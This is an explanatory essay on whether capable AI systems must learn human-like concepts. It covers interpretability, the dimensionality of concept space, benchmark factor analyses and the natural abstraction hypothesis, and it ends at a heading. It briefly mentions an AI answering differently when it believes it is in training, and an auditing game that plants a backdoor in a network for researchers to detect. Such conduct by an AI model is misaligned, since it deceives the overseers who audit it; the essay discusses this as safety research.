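# Must Capable AI Systems Learn Human-Like Concepts? How Many Dimensions the Space of Abstractions Has

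## What is being asked, and how did the question arise?

Present-day AI systems usually learn their categories from training data instead of being given them by developers. People also sort things into categories, such as trees, rivers, promises and betrayals. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how closely a system's categories must match human ones once it equals or surpasses human ability. Some expect a capable system to end up with roughly the categories people have, because those categories work. Others think it could become just as capable with categories that no person has ever used. Part of the disagreement is about how many dimensions the space of abstractions has, meaning whether whole systems of categories can differ in only a few independent ways or in very many.

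### Trees, concepts and networks

An abstraction is a description that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. Someone who calls a particular oak a tree conveys that it is tall and woody and will probably still be standing next week, but leaves out the number of leaves, the fungus on one root and the position of every molecule. The online essay *What is Abstraction?* gives the example of a gas. A physicist can ignore the individual particles, keep a few statistics such as their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very precisely.

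A concept is an abstraction that a person or system uses repeatedly to sort, predict or reason. "Tree" is a concept for most people, but "the oak with the fungus on one root" is an abstraction most would use once and forget. A concept system is the set of all the concepts that one person, culture or AI system uses. The space of abstractions is the set of all possible concept systems, arranged so that similar ones are close together.

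The space of abstractions is easy to confuse with "thingspace", another term from the debate. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes thingspace as a space where each point stands for an object and each of the object's characteristics, such as mass or volume, has one or more dimensions. The concept "tree" picks out a region of thingspace, while a single point in the space of abstractions stands for an entire way of dividing thingspace into regions.

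Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "tree", through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic until the outputs are good. Each layer turns the photograph into a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of it at that layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of these lists. For example, the further a photograph's list lies along the direction for "bark", the more strongly the network represents bark. A network can label trees correctly without having a feature that matches the human concept "tree", because it might get most photographs right from the texture of leaves alone.

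### Olah's curve

The debate took shape in a few posts and comments from the winter of 2019–2020. At the time, Chris Olah led the Clarity team at the AI company OpenAI. The team worked on interpretability, which means using a network's internal numbers to find out what it has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do. Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time.

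The post includes a curve that Olah liked to use, which plots how interpretable models are against how capable they are. The curve starts high with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone who can read the coefficients can see what it does. The curve drops for somewhat stronger models, which are messier. Olah's theory was that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations, while models with more capacity have crisper concepts, so the curve rises again. He had found InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the curve to keep rising until around human-level performance. Beyond that, he guessed, it would fall again as models used crisp but increasingly alien concepts.

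One reader asked where Olah would put AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Olah replied that he could only speculate without examining it, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped that people could understand them with effort. He pictured the downward slope as abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master, so at least those near its start would be difficult rather than impossible to learn. Hubinger suspected that the second fall occurred only because an unaided human was doing the inspecting, and that an overseer with AI assistance might keep up for much longer.

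A comparison of two image classifiers is weak evidence for a curve that extends beyond human ability. Daniel Filan made a related complaint in a later review of the post. He argued that the stronger classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that nobody can reason about those concepts with much confidence without knowing how a network constructs them. Researchers have since tested the rising part of the curve.

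### The exchange over Shah's guess

Rohin Shah held much the same view before Hubinger's post came out. AI Impacts, a research group, had interviewed him and three other researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default", and he summarised the interviews in an edition of his Alignment Newsletter titled *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*. He guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they started using the concepts that people use. He also guessed that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find better concepts that are alien to us. But systems that are, say, "10x more intelligent than us" would probably still use human-understandable ones, which should make them significantly easier to oversee. For anything much stronger, he suggested handing the problem to those 10x systems. He added that most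 of his optimism about safety came from elsewhere.

On the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter objected that this reasoning "seems to assume that abstraction space is 1 dimensional", since only then would a system have to use human concepts on its way from subhuman to superhuman ability. The commenter argued that the space is probably high-dimensional, as it is for most things that take many bits of information to describe. A human-level system must have abstractions that predict as well as ours, but they need not resemble ours, and the commenter thought they would not unless somebody designed the system from a detailed neurological model of human beings.

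The first reply argued that abstractions vary less freely than this, because the world itself (the "territory", as opposed to anyone's map of it) largely determines them. Trees are a recurring pattern on Earth, so aliens who paid attention would notice the same cluster of things. They would also notice the patterns of human behaviour that we call anger and sadness, even without human-like minds. Shah wrote that he had the same response.

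Richard Ngo, another participant, accepted the point for trees but not for betrayal, because what counts as a betrayal depends on how human minds work, which depends in turn on other people's abstractions. He thought an AI system was reasonably likely to share our low-level abstractions but much less likely to share our high-level ones, unless developers did something to bring that about. This worried him because most of the key human values are very high-level. Shah answered that early AI systems will have to deal with people, which gives them good reason to develop the concept of betrayal. A system that didn't deal with people might well lack that concept, just as a system that didn't deal with Earth might lack the concept of a tree.

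Donald Hobson then defended the objection. If the world fixed abstractions, he would expect networks that label photographs as well as people do to make the same mistakes as people. They do so only in part. For example, one network had labelled a dark shiny stone a sea lion. He added that there may be many clusters in thingspace as tight and as useful as "tree" that people can't conceptualise, and that we wouldn't know if there were. Shah replied that the networks were still much worse than people at other visual tasks. He said their low-level features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, made sense to people, and he attributed their strange high-level concepts to a narrow task on which bad concepts are good enough. Hobson proposed checking this against small children, who should have similar concepts if strange concepts are merely bad ones. If children's concepts are no better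 but are strange in other ways, then there is more than one way for concepts to be bad, and perhaps more than one way for them to be good.

Neither side had much data. Shah conceded that theory could not rule out Hobson's scenarios, but said it also gave no reason to accept them.

### What "dimension" means here

People who write about abstraction use the word "dimension" for at least three quantities, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

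The commenter was talking about the number of axes along which whole concept systems differ. Suppose two people agree about everything except how tall a plant must be to count as a tree. A single number, the cut-off height, separates their concept systems. Now suppose each has 10,000 concepts, and each concept's border can shift independently. Locating a concept system then takes 10,000 numbers, and two systems could predict equally well while differing in nearly all of them. The borders might instead tend to shift together, for instance because people who draw fine distinctions among plants draw them everywhere. One number for fineness would then locate each concept system well enough. Such a space is effectively low-dimensional, meaning its useful members lie near a set that a few numbers can describe, however large the space is.

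"Dimension" can also mean how many numbers a single summary needs. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a summary of his research programme, writes that we can divide the world into chunks whose summaries are low-dimensional "compared to our high-dimensional world". The standard example is the gas, summarised by a handful of statistics instead of a position and a velocity for every particle. This doesn't directly address the commenter's objection, because each of those 10,000 concepts might need only three numbers per object, and there could still be an enormous variety of ways to choose the 10,000. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview of the idea, separates three claims: that the world allows short summaries, that people's everyday concepts are those summaries, and that many kinds of mind would converge on them.

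Finally, we can count the coordinates that a representation uses. A network might turn every photograph into a list of 1,000 numbers, yet the lists for real photographs might all lie close to a curved surface on which 20 coordinates are enough to locate any of them. The data would then have an intrinsic dimension of 20, meaning the number of coordinates needed to locate points within the data set. Researchers can measure intrinsic dimension, but it doesn't show whether a network sorts photographs as people do. Two networks could both have representations of intrinsic dimension 20 and sort photographs quite differently, and a network that used all 1,000 coordinates could sort them just as people do.

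### Human-like and human-understandable concepts

In his guess, Shah shifts from the concepts that humans "are using" to "human-understandable concepts", which are different ideas. A human-like concept sorts things much as a concept in common human use does. A human-understandable concept is one that people could learn, whether or not anyone uses it now.

Someone who has lived only in the tropics may have no concept of snow, but will learn it within minutes of encountering some. People can also learn harder concepts, though over a longer time. Hobson mentioned entropy, a physicist's measure of disorder, and inclusive genetic fitness, a biologist's measure of how well an organism spreads its genes, including by helping relatives. Nobody had either concept for most of history, but undergraduates now learn both. An AI system that used entropy in 1500 would have had a concept that was human-understandable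 but not human-like.

Hobson's own example of an alien concept belongs to the same class. He proposed taking a good concept and adding wiggles to its border, so that "bird" excludes the ostrich and includes the duck-billed platypus. Anyone can learn that category from one sentence. Ten thousand categories, each with its own exceptions, would be much harder to learn. Whether people can understand a concept system therefore depends on how much there is to learn as well as on how strange each concept is.

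Writers on the natural abstraction hypothesis do not always say which version they mean. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* states it in terms of the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. According to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?*, the hypothesis implies that a very powerful AI would think in concepts that humans *can* understand, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejects both. In a passage quoted in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubts that the contents of the language model GPT-3 would translate into comprehensible human thinking at all.

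### Why overseers need to know

People mostly learn what concepts other people have by asking them. Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, notes that this works only if the other party is honest, has a language and roughly shares the asker's concepts. Current AI systems have a language, but it is much less clear whether they are honest or roughly share our concepts. When a system answers a question, it may be reporting what it has worked out or producing what a person would have said, and its answer may depend on whether it believes it is in training.

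The obvious alternative is to look inside the system. Hubinger reports that Olah mainly had auditing in mind. Before releasing a model, its developers would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would throw the model away and try again. Olah's team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The second researcher has a chance because "dog", "cat" and "rifle" are familiar concepts. If the altered concept were human-understandable but unfamiliar, the researcher would have to notice that there was something to learn and then learn it. If people could not learn the concept at all, they could only test the system's behaviour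 from outside.

Human-like concepts would not be enough to make an AI system easy to understand or direct. Filan observed in his review that neuroscientists still struggle to recover human concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain, even though other people find those concepts easy. In the discussion of Shah's newsletter, Wentworth added that even if a system has learned a concept of human values, its developers need some way to point to that concept inside it before they can make the system act on it. Unfamiliar concepts could also cause trouble without being in the majority. Hobson imagined a system in which a third of the concepts are worse than ours, a third about as good and a third better, and he thought people would find even that system hard to understand.

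## Must a path from subhuman to superhuman ability pass through human concepts?

The commenter who objected to Shah's guess claimed that a system has to use human concepts on the way to superhuman ability only if the space of abstractions has one dimension. We can test this with a toy model. Each point in the space represents a concept system, and its quality is a number that measures how well a learner with those concepts would predict and act. People occupy one point. A learner starts at a point with low quality and ends at one with high quality, and we want to know whether it comes near the human point on the way.

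### One axis

Suppose there is a single axis from 0 to 1, where quality equals position and people are at 0.5. A learner that moves continuously from 0.1 to 0.9 has to cross 0.5. On these assumptions, Shah's guess holds for any system that improves gradually.

A learner that moves in jumps could go from 0.45 straight to 0.6 and never have human concepts. Shah acknowledged in the same edition of the Alignment Newsletter that his case for interpretable systems is weak if AI progress is discontinuous, though he thought gradual progress much more likely. A commenter imagined a company spending $1 billion on an automated search for network designs and finding one for AGI when no earlier model had come close. Shah answered that almost-good designs are easier to find than good ones, so a $100 million search would already have found an almost-good one. This is a reasonable argument against jumps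 in quality, but it doesn't rule out jumps in concepts, because two separately trained networks could be nearly equal in quality and still have quite different concepts.

A learner on a single axis can also miss human concepts if quality doesn't keep rising from one end of the axis to the other. For example, the axis could run from −1 to 1, with quality measured as the distance from zero and people still at 0.5. A learner that moves from −0.1 to −0.9 then improves the whole way and reaches human quality at −0.5, one unit away from people.

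### Two axes, and ten

With a second axis, we can define quality as the average of the two coordinates, (x + y)/2, and place people at (0.5, 0.5). A learner at (0.1, 0.1) might first improve only y, reaching (0.1, 0.9), and then only x, reaching (0.9, 0.9). Its quality rises continuously from 0.1 to 0.9, but when it reaches human quality at (0.1, 0.9), it is still √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, away from people. This is possible because people occupy only one point on the line of points with human quality.

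As the number of axes grows, a system quickly becomes less likely to land near people by chance. Suppose a system counts as human-like if it is within 0.1 of people on each of d independent axes, and its position on each axis is random. That range covers at most a fifth of each axis, so the chance of being human-like on all of them is at most 0.2 to the power d, which is one in 25 for two axes and about one in ten million for ten. Counting only systems whose average quality exactly equals that of people raises the chance a little, because one fewer coordinate has to match. With people in the middle of every axis, the chance for ten axes is then about one in two million.

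This calculation supports the commenter, but it depends heavily on the assumptions of randomness and independence. If the ten coordinates tended to move together, so that two numbers determined all of them, the chance would again be closer to one in 25. The commenter inferred that the space is high-dimensional because abstractions take many bits to describe. But the length of a description reflects the number of coordinates, while the calculation depends on how freely those coordinates vary among systems that work well.

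### A ridge

The average also lets a system make up for any weakness in x with enough y, which is often wrong. A doctor, for example, gains little from very fine distinctions among diseases without equally fine distinctions among treatments. We can represent this by subtracting a penalty for imbalance, so that quality becomes (x + y)/2 − |x − y|.

| Position | Quality as a plain average | Quality with the penalty |
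|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| (0.5, 0.5), people | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The diagonal is now a ridge. From (0.1, 0.1), raising x alone makes the learner worse, but raising both coordinates makes it better. A learner that starts on the diagonal and always climbs in the steepest direction stays on the diagonal, and it reaches the human position, (0.5, 0.5), exactly when it reaches human quality. The space still has two dimensions, so the commenter's "only if" is false.

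Even with the ridge, Shah's guess can fail. A learner that accepts any improvement, not just the steepest, can drift off the diagonal. For example, a move from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.2) raises its quality from 0.10 to 0.15. The starting point also matters. A learner that starts at (0.1, 0.9) and climbs by the steepest route reaches human quality at (0.58, 0.74), about 0.25 from people. That is much closer than 0.57, but the learner joins the diagonal only at (0.7, 0.7), after it has passed human quality.

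People might also be off the ridge. If they were at (0.6, 0.4), perhaps because of some accident of human senses or history, their quality would be 0.3. A learner on the diagonal would reach the same quality at (0.3, 0.3), about 0.32 away from people.

So the answer depends on the shape of the quality landscape as well as the number of axes. Someone who expects human-like concepts in a high-dimensional space needs to believe that the landscape has a ridge, that learners find it before they reach human quality, and that people are on it. The reply that the world largely determines abstractions is in effect such a claim, since any learner would do better by following real clusters such as trees.

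### Adding noise to a better concept

Hobson argued that other concepts exist at the human level of quality. The argument starts from Shah's own expectation that sufficiently intelligent systems will find better, alien concepts. Hobson pointed out that you can add random noise to one of these, such as classing the platypus as a bird, until it is only as good as the human concept but still alien.

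Shah replied that if people lack the alien concept, that is presumably because they don't have enough data, computing power or some other resource to find it. An AI system at human level would face the same limit. Finding the noisy version would presumably take the same resources, so the system wouldn't find that either.

I think Hobson and Shah are answering different questions, and the toy model shows why. Hobson's argument shows that a point exists, while Shah's reply is about whether any path reaches it in time.

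Shah is right that a weak learner can't reach the noisy concept by first finding the good one and then degrading it, but a learner can have a rough concept without having the finished one. A student can use a rough idea of entropy long before mastering it, and a half-trained network might likewise have a crude version of an alien concept that it will refine later. If crude versions take much less data or computing power than finished ones, Shah's reply is much weaker.

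The reply also assumes that people and AI systems have the same limits. *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 newsletter essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, lists some human ones: people are bad at probability, have poor working memory, do arithmetic slowly and run their brains on about 20 watts. AI developers don't face that energy limit. People might be unable to learn a concept that requires holding thousands of small facts in mind at once, while a system that is worse than people at most other things might learn it easily.

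Hobson's example is a system with a third of its concepts below the human level, a third at it and a third above it. People would struggle to understand that system even if every concept could be ranked on a single scale from worse to better, so the example doesn't depend on alien concepts that are as good as human ones. He concluded that developers need to get a system's concepts very close to human ones and be confident that they have.

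An overseer who wants to follow a decision has to follow every concept behind it. If a decision depends on five concepts drawn at random from this system, the chance that all five are at the human level is one in 243. If the overseer can also follow the cruder concepts, it is enough that none of the five is above the human level, but the chance of that is still only about 13%. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since people could learn many of the better concepts, and a real decision draws on related concepts instead of random ones. But they show that a system can be human-level on average and still rarely make a decision using only human-level concepts.

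### Is ability a single scale?

Words such as "subhuman", "human-level" and "10x more intelligent" imply that systems can be ranked on a single scale. If they can't, there may be no single moment at which a system passes people, and so no one answer to what concepts it has at that moment.

The economist Robin Hanson and Shah, both interviewed for the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed about this. Hanson expected intelligence to be a collection of tools, none very general, that people would have to find one by one. In that case, a system could be far ahead of people on some tasks and far behind on others for a long time. Shah thought that a few underlying factors, such as the ability to process culture, let people learn a great many tasks quickly, and that almost all tasks require near-human levels of those factors. If so, a system should overtake people on many tasks at about the same time.

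Even if abilities can be ranked from worse to better, the steps between ranks may not be equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. This doesn't undermine the crossing argument, which requires only a ranking. But calling a system "10x more intelligent" requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful, which nobody has.

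There is better evidence on whether different abilities rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor to explain this. Researchers now apply the same methods to the scores of language models (networks trained to predict text) on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems.

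A common method is principal component analysis. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between the models, the second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component would capture about a tenth of the variation if ten tests were unrelated, and all of it if they ranked and spaced the models identically. For people, it usually captures 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

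Language models tend to show a stronger general factor than that. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors as well but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and they acknowledged that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor.

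Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got a similar result from 77 models that had received only their initial training. Their first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three components together captured about 97%. They described the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, each capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power spent on training:

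capability ≈ θ × log(computing power) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families, and θ can also differ between capabilities. Two families can thus reach the same overall level with different mixtures of reasoning and programming ability, just as two learners can cross the line of human quality at different points. Ruan and colleagues also found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models follow smooth S-shaped curves, which is some evidence against jumps in quality.

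The general factor is weaker in later data. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half the variation in scores. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, separated models that were good at long computer tasks from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

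### How solid is the general factor?

Some of the agreement between tests comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But it notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers a long period will correlate with nearly everything. Krakauer removed the linear effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The first component's share of the variation then fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

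Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four tests, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, when developers began to sell models that reason at length before answering. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer concedes is too few to confirm a second factor. Across all the models together, the first component still captures over 90% of the variation on the same tests.

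After removing the general factor from five tests, Krakauer also found mostly negative correlations, with an average of −0.24, and took them as a sign of specialisation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five tests had almost equal weights in that factor. Removing it forces what is left of the scores to sum to about zero, which makes the average correlation close to −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

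The results also depend on which tests and models are included. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an earlier analysis by Ilić, which found one general factor, with one by Burnell and colleagues, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. An analysis with no spatial tests can't reveal a spatial factor. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low on its overall index despite being very capable in their own domain. Such a model could have superhuman concepts in that domain while scoring far below people on the index.

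### Uneven ability

People who use current AI systems often describe their ability as "jagged", meaning excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. The Algorithmic Bridge traces the idea to 2023. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a circle and AI ability as an irregular blob inside it that grows until it nearly fills the circle. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew the AI blob as a star whose spikes get longer while the gaps between them stay deep. He then redrew the human circle as a star too, because people seem well-rounded only when we measure ability by what people can do.

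The essay gives ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, as an example of a deep gap, which was fair at the time. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, it reported that leading models scored below 1%, although people can solve all of them. But such gaps can close quickly. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, had also been hard for language models, and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on it in December 2024. So at least one of the gaps was much less permanent than Fraser's star suggests.

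A gap doesn't have to be permanent, however, to matter for the path argument. The learner that went through (0.1, 0.9) ended up at (0.9, 0.9), with no gap, but still missed people by 0.57 on the way. The argument depends on how uneven a system is while its overall ability is near the human level. In early 2026, leading models could already do difficult mathematics but still failed almost completely at games that people can solve, which looks much more like the corner than the diagonal. This is only an analogy, because the scores measure ability, while positions in the toy model represent concepts.

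### Why one factor in scores does not mean one axis of concepts

Even if every benchmark ranked all models in the same order, it would not follow that their concept systems lie along one axis.

A score records only the number of right answers. Two models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right have the same score, even though they might sort the world quite differently. If their mistakes are independent, we should expect exactly one of them to be right on 32 of the questions.

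A general factor can also arise without any general ability. Krakauer recalls a 1916 theory by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and scores correlate because the samples overlap. If 1,000 unrelated skills all vary equally and each test adds up a random 730 of them, any two tests will share about 533 skills, and their correlation will be about 533/730, or 0.73. This matches the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found, even though the skills span 1,000 dimensions.

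Epoch AI describes a commercial version of the same problem. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and thinks heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though developers might spend that money even if training generalised well.

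Finally, a component describes differences among the models in the table, which usually doesn't include people. Suppose a series of models moves along a straight line in the two-axis space, from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.9). A single component would capture all the variation between them, but the line is parallel to the diagonal and doesn't pass through the human position at (0.5, 0.5). When the models reach human quality, measured by the plain average, they are at (0.35, 0.65), about 0.21 from people.

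## Does the world itself determine which abstractions are useful?

The toy landscape had a ridge only because we put a penalty for imbalance into the formula. Someone who expects capable systems to share human concepts needs a reason to think the real world has a similar ridge. The most developed attempt to give such a reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has worked on since about 2020.

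The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims: abstractability (the world allows short summaries), human-compatibility (people's everyday concepts are those summaries), and convergence (many kinds of mind would learn them). In Wentworth's version, a summary has to contain all the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. Abstractability could be true even if the other two claims are false.

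### What remains of a gas at a distance

Suppose we measure the position and velocity of all 10²³ gas particles in a sealed box at noon, to ten decimal places. Each collision magnifies the measurement errors, because a small error in where two particles touch becomes a larger error in which way they bounce. After enough collisions, the noon measurements no longer help us predict where any particular particle is. But collisions don't change the total energy or the number of particles, and the walls fix the volume. These three numbers are as accurate an hour later as they were at noon, and are enough to predict the pressure.

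Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why the same limit might apply to a system much more intelligent than people. Suppose we want to predict the velocity of particle number 57 after a very long time. Someone who knew the initial state precisely enough, and had enough computing power to simulate every collision, could calculate it. Anyone with substantially less information or computing power can only give a probability for each velocity, and the best such probabilities depend only on the average energy. Soares called the range between these two cases "a vast barren plateau", because being cleverer within it doesn't improve the prediction. A superhuman system that can't simulate every particle would therefore need the concept of energy or something equivalent to it.

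*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gives a more everyday example. A mouse fleeing from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs is moving, because noise wipes out the effects of the hairs' movements before they could reach the mouse in any predictable way. An animal with different goals could ignore the hairs for the same reason.

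Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalizes this idea to any chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, as in the game where players whisper a message down a line. Information about the start of the chain can never increase from one step to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each step passes on nearly all the information it receives. In the long run, the only information left is whatever the chain transmits perfectly. If each player gets a yes-or-no message wrong 10% of the time, for example, the twentieth player's version is right only 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

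Wentworth also ran an early simulation of a random network in which each variable was a weighted sum of others plus noise. He compared distant regions of 110 variables each and found that about 3 to 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, captured what the regions had in common. This supports abstractability for that kind of network. It provides little evidence about human-compatibility, since people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

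### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but that helps explain what we do observe. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions. Mediation means that once you know the latent, learning about one part of the system doesn't help you predict the others. Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, observing the particles in one chunk doesn't help you predict those in a distant one.

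For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and someone flips it 1,000 times. Alice sees the first 500 flips and Bob sees the other 500. If Alice gets 400 heads, she should expect Bob to get about 400 too. But if she already knew that the bias was 0.8, her own flips would not help her predict his any better, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The bias approximately satisfies redundancy. For a nearly fair coin, an estimate from 500 flips has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. The gap between two such estimates is typically √2 times as large, or about 0.03, so Alice and Bob will nearly agree. Redundancy depends on how we divide the flips. The bias is redundant across two halves but not across 1,000 separate flips, because a single flip gives very little information about it.

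The parity of the flips is whether the total number of heads is odd or even. It summarizes the flips in just one bit, but it isn't a natural latent. If the coin is fair, someone who has seen 999 of the flips still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity, because the missing flip decides it. Parity also fails mediation, because knowing that the total is even tells Alice almost nothing about the coin's bias. Her 400 heads are still a good reason to expect about 400 from Bob.

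### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a theory of the same observations, with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice's latent can be calculated from any such latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

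Mediation means that any information the two parts share must also be in Bob's latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be calculated from either part, so it belongs to that shared information and Bob's latent must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use the entire first part as his latent, because once you know the first part, the second adds no information about it. He could equally use the entire second part. If Alice's latent can be calculated whichever he chooses, it must be redundant. And if Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can be calculated from the other.

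The theorem also holds approximately, with a limit on the error. Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. This is small because the two majorities are likely to differ only if the bias is very close to 0.5. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the first majority to within about 0.12 bits, twice 0.058.

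This guarantee has two limits that matter for AI systems. One is that Bob's latent may contain Alice's concept only in the sense that a list of 500 flips contains the bias. An overseer who looked inside Bob would find the list and might never find a number for the bias. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect systems to represent the concept more directly, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system that can carry only limited information between parts of a problem should tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, so a system that has to cope with missing inputs should tend to keep track of it.

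The theorem's other limit is that it assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions. This assumption fails wherever an AI system predicts much better than people do, so the theorem is least useful in those areas. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observations in question, so the theorem could still apply to trees even if the system were far ahead of people in chemistry.

### How many natural abstractions are there?

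Even if every system has a short summary, there may be a huge number of natural abstractions overall. Jenner and colleagues divide convergence into smaller claims, one of which is that most systems learn subsets of the same natural abstractions. They point out that these subsets might not overlap much. For example, if there were 100,000 natural abstractions and two systems each used a random 10,000, they would share only about 1,000.

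Real systems don't choose abstractions at random. The hypothesis also includes the claim that general-purpose minds can learn almost any natural abstraction they come across. If so, people could understand the 9,000 abstractions that only the other system uses, even though those abstractions aren't human-like. Jenner and colleagues add that some might track more detail than human minds can handle.

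Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. On this view, there is no continuous range of natural concepts that are almost "tree". A mind's values and surroundings affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones exist. His main evidence is that people can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if every word had countless slightly different possible meanings.

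One commenter objected that concepts should shift continuously with a learner's values, training and senses. Wentworth responded with a picture of points in six clusters. Different algorithms might find all six, or merge them into three, two or one. They might also draw the borders slightly differently, but we wouldn't expect a continuous range of answers between six clusters and one.

If Wentworth is right, Hobson's category of birds that includes the platypus isn't a natural abstraction. But discreteness wouldn't make the space of abstractions low-dimensional. If there were 100,000 natural abstractions, specifying which ones a system uses could take up to 100,000 yes-or-no answers. The space would be effectively low-dimensional only if those answers were closely related, for example if every system that had a given concept also had the same thousands of others.

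The theorems don't establish discreteness either. Jenner and colleagues use the example of a rotating gear. You can estimate both its rotation speed and its temperature from any small patch of it, so you can also estimate any mixture of the two, such as the speed plus twice the temperature. The mathematics treats everything the patches reveal as one block of information and gives no reason to divide it into speed and temperature instead of two mixtures.

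Human-compatibility needs separate evidence too, because people might not use the natural summary even when one exists. A metal spoon and a wooden spoon in the same room have the same temperature, but the metal one feels colder because it draws heat out of the hand faster. The everyday idea of a cold object therefore depends partly on how heat flows from the hand. People eventually developed the concept of temperature, but for most of history they managed without clearly distinguishing it from how hot or cold things feel.

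### Unique abstractions or useful ones?

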